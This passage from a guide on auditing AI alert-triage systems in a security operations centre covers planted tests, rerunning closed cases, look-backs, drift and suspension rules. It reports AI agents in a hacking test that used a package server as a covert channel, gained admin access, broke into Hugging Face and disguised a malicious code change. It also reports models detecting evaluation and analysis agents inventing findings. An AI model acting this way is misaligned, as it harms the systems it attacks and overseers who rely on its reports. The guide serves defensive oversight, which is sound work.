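The agent also mustn't be able to recognise the test. A machine called "redteam-02" or a test that always runs on Monday morning would give it away. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026) cites cases where models detected that they were under evaluation, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in real use. The SOC should keep its list of planted attacks outside the systems the agent can search, and one person should be able to stop a test before it triggers containment of a working server.

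#### Rerunning closed cases with a second system

A second system can reread every closed case for far less than analysts would cost. At AIDA's price of about $0.109 per alert, rereading 8,960 cases a day would cost roughly $980. If the second system wrongly escalates 1.2% of harmless alerts, as AIDA did in ALERT-BENCH, analysts would get about 105 false alarms a day along with up to five missed attacks. Up to one in 22 of the cases they read would then be a missed attack, compared with one in 1,792 in a random sample.

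The real result will probably be worse, because two systems often miss the same attacks, especially if they use the same model. The second system should therefore use a different model and choose its own searches, without access to the first system's verdict or explanation.

Refusals can also spoil a rerun. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the intruder's actions with commercial models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers. METR had a similar problem until OpenAI gave it a version of the model without those filters. In an audit, a model would mainly refuse the cases that look most like attacks, so an auditor has to count each refused case as unread.

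METR's experience also shows how much checking an AI auditor needs. Most transcripts were very long, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to do most of the reading. Over six days, the agents used an estimated $400,000 worth of model time and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Some of their errors went unnoticed for a while. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

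The analysis agents often adopted the perspective of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face with an innocent-sounding description. The analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive, and a second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem. A model that reviews a closed alert could similarly accept the original agent's explanation that the activity was harmless, which is another reason to withhold that explanation from the reviewing model.

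METR's investigators checked their agents' work by tracing the 100 messages, reading selected passages themselves, and comparing reconstructed times with 20 exact timestamps from OpenAI. These checks covered only particular results, and METR says it had to defer to the agents on much else. It could not rule out that the agents had deliberately deceived it, partly because GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack. METR still believes it could not have completed the investigation in the available time without AI. For a SOC, the lesson is to have a second system choose which cases people reread, and to have a person open the records before anyone counts an error.

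#### Threat hunting and look-back

When threat hunters find an intrusion, the SOC should check whether it had earlier dismissed alerts from the same machine or account. But hunters can search only for signs they have thought of. In METR's investigation, for example, OpenAI assembled the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for indicators of known intrusion steps. A later check by OpenAI suggested that these transcripts contained only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack. After a broader search for any use of the message board, the transcripts covered over 90% of the activity on the board.

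A look-back starts from a confirmed incident. The SOC lists every machine, account and address involved, finds all the alerts about them from before it discovered the incident, and audits the ones it dismissed. The search should reach back well before the first known malicious action, since investigators often find earlier ones as they continue.

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, published in August 2026, describes a decision that a review of closed cases would examine. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged a port sweep inside the research environment. Responders traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were using a software package server as a message board and a route to other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test didn't have to stop.

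The responders had correctly identified the source of the activity, but their decision about what to do was questionable, and possibly the extent of their search was too. Agents had already gained administrator access to the package server on 26 June, but OpenAI describes finding evidence of this only after another alert on 5 July. OpenAI then took the server offline and fixed the weakness. Agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July through a different weakness.

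Stopping the test in June might therefore not have prevented the July intrusion, although OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. People made this decision, so it is not evidence of the error rate of AI triage, but it shows why a case audit has to examine the action as well as the facts behind it.

Look-backs tend to underestimate how much a system misses. A SOC often discovers an attack because the system escalated at least one alert from it, so attacks for which the system dismissed every alert are rarely counted.

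### Noticing when the system changes

A system that did well in its first audit can get worse without anyone changing the agent. The provider may update the model, an engineer may broaden a detection rule, or a software update may rename a log field so that existing searches return nothing.

Official guidance describes the problem but doesn't yet offer a tested routine. Rao and colleagues wrote their report for NIST, the US standards agency, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers. They argue that tests before deployment can't cover the conditions of real use. They list six categories of monitoring: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. For a SOC, these include checking whether the system still catches attacks (functionality), whether its log searches still work (operations) and whether analysts can understand its verdicts (human factors).

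The unsolved difficulties the report lists include detecting drift (gradual change in how a system performs) and keeping logs across scattered infrastructure. The report also leaves open how often to monitor and how much of the monitoring people should check, so a SOC has to set its own limits.

The false-negative rate itself changes too invisibly for daily monitoring. If missed attacks doubled from 5 to 10 a day, a random sample of 300 closures would still find none 72% of the time. Other figures respond much faster and need no labels:

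- The share of alerts dismissed, for each detection rule
- The share of searches that fail or return nothing, for each log source
- The average number of searches before a dismissal
- The share of cases that the model refuses to handle
- The share of dismissals that analysts overturn

Suppose a rule produces 400 alerts a day and the system normally dismisses 90% of them. Chance alone typically moves this share by about 1.5 percentage points from one day to the next. A jump to 95% would stand out within a day. The cause could be harmless, such as a new backup program that triggers the rule, so reviewers should read some of the additional dismissals before blaming the model.

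Before a planned switch to a new model or prompt, the SOC can run the old and new versions on the same live alerts for a week, letting only the old one close cases. Analysts then read the alerts on which the two disagree. Rerunning a fixed set of past attacks every week can reveal changes that the provider didn't announce. These reruns only work if the original logs are still available and the agent can't find the old verdicts in its memory.

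A new detection rule has no closed cases to compare with. Until the SOC has reviewed enough closed cases from that rule, people should decide on its alerts, even if the system handles similar rules well.

### When to withdraw automatic closure

The SOC should choose the conditions for withdrawing automatic closure before it needs them, because a team that depends on the system will find reasons to keep it running. The limits also have to allow for bad luck. Suppose the SOC plants 20 independent attacks a month and considers a false-negative rate of 3% acceptable but 20% unacceptable:

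| Rule | Chance of suspending a system that misses 3% | Chance of suspending a system that misses 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend after one miss | 46% | 99% |
| Suspend after two misses | 12% | 93% |

After one miss, it is better to audit the miss immediately and suspend automatic closure only for that kind of alert, because suspending it for all alerts would stop a good system almost every second month. Two misses in a month would justify a wider suspension.

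Some events call for action without any statistics:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A log source stops sending records | Hold open the alerts that depend on it |
| The model or prompt changes without a comparison | Have people approve dismissals until the fixed set of past attacks has run |
| The trace of a dismissed alert is missing or incomplete | Reopen the alert |
| An audit confirms a missed attack | Suspend closure for that kind of alert and search past traces for the same first wrong step |

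To withdraw the system, a SOC also needs a fallback it can staff. Returning all 8,960 daily closures to analysts would take 11,200 hours a day at 75 minutes each, so most of the alerts would stay unread. The plan should specify which kinds of alert people will read first, which an older playbook can handle, and which can wait.

Before restoring automatic closure, the team should repeat the failed test and several variations of it. It also has to recheck the cases that the faulty version closed. If a model update on 3 March caused the problem and a planted attack revealed it on 20 March, 17 days of closures are in doubt, or about 152,000 cases in the example SOC. That is too many for people to reread, so the team would rerun them with the repaired system and have people read the cases where the verdict changes. Planting test attacks every week instead of every month would usually shorten the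 time between a fault appearing and the team finding it.
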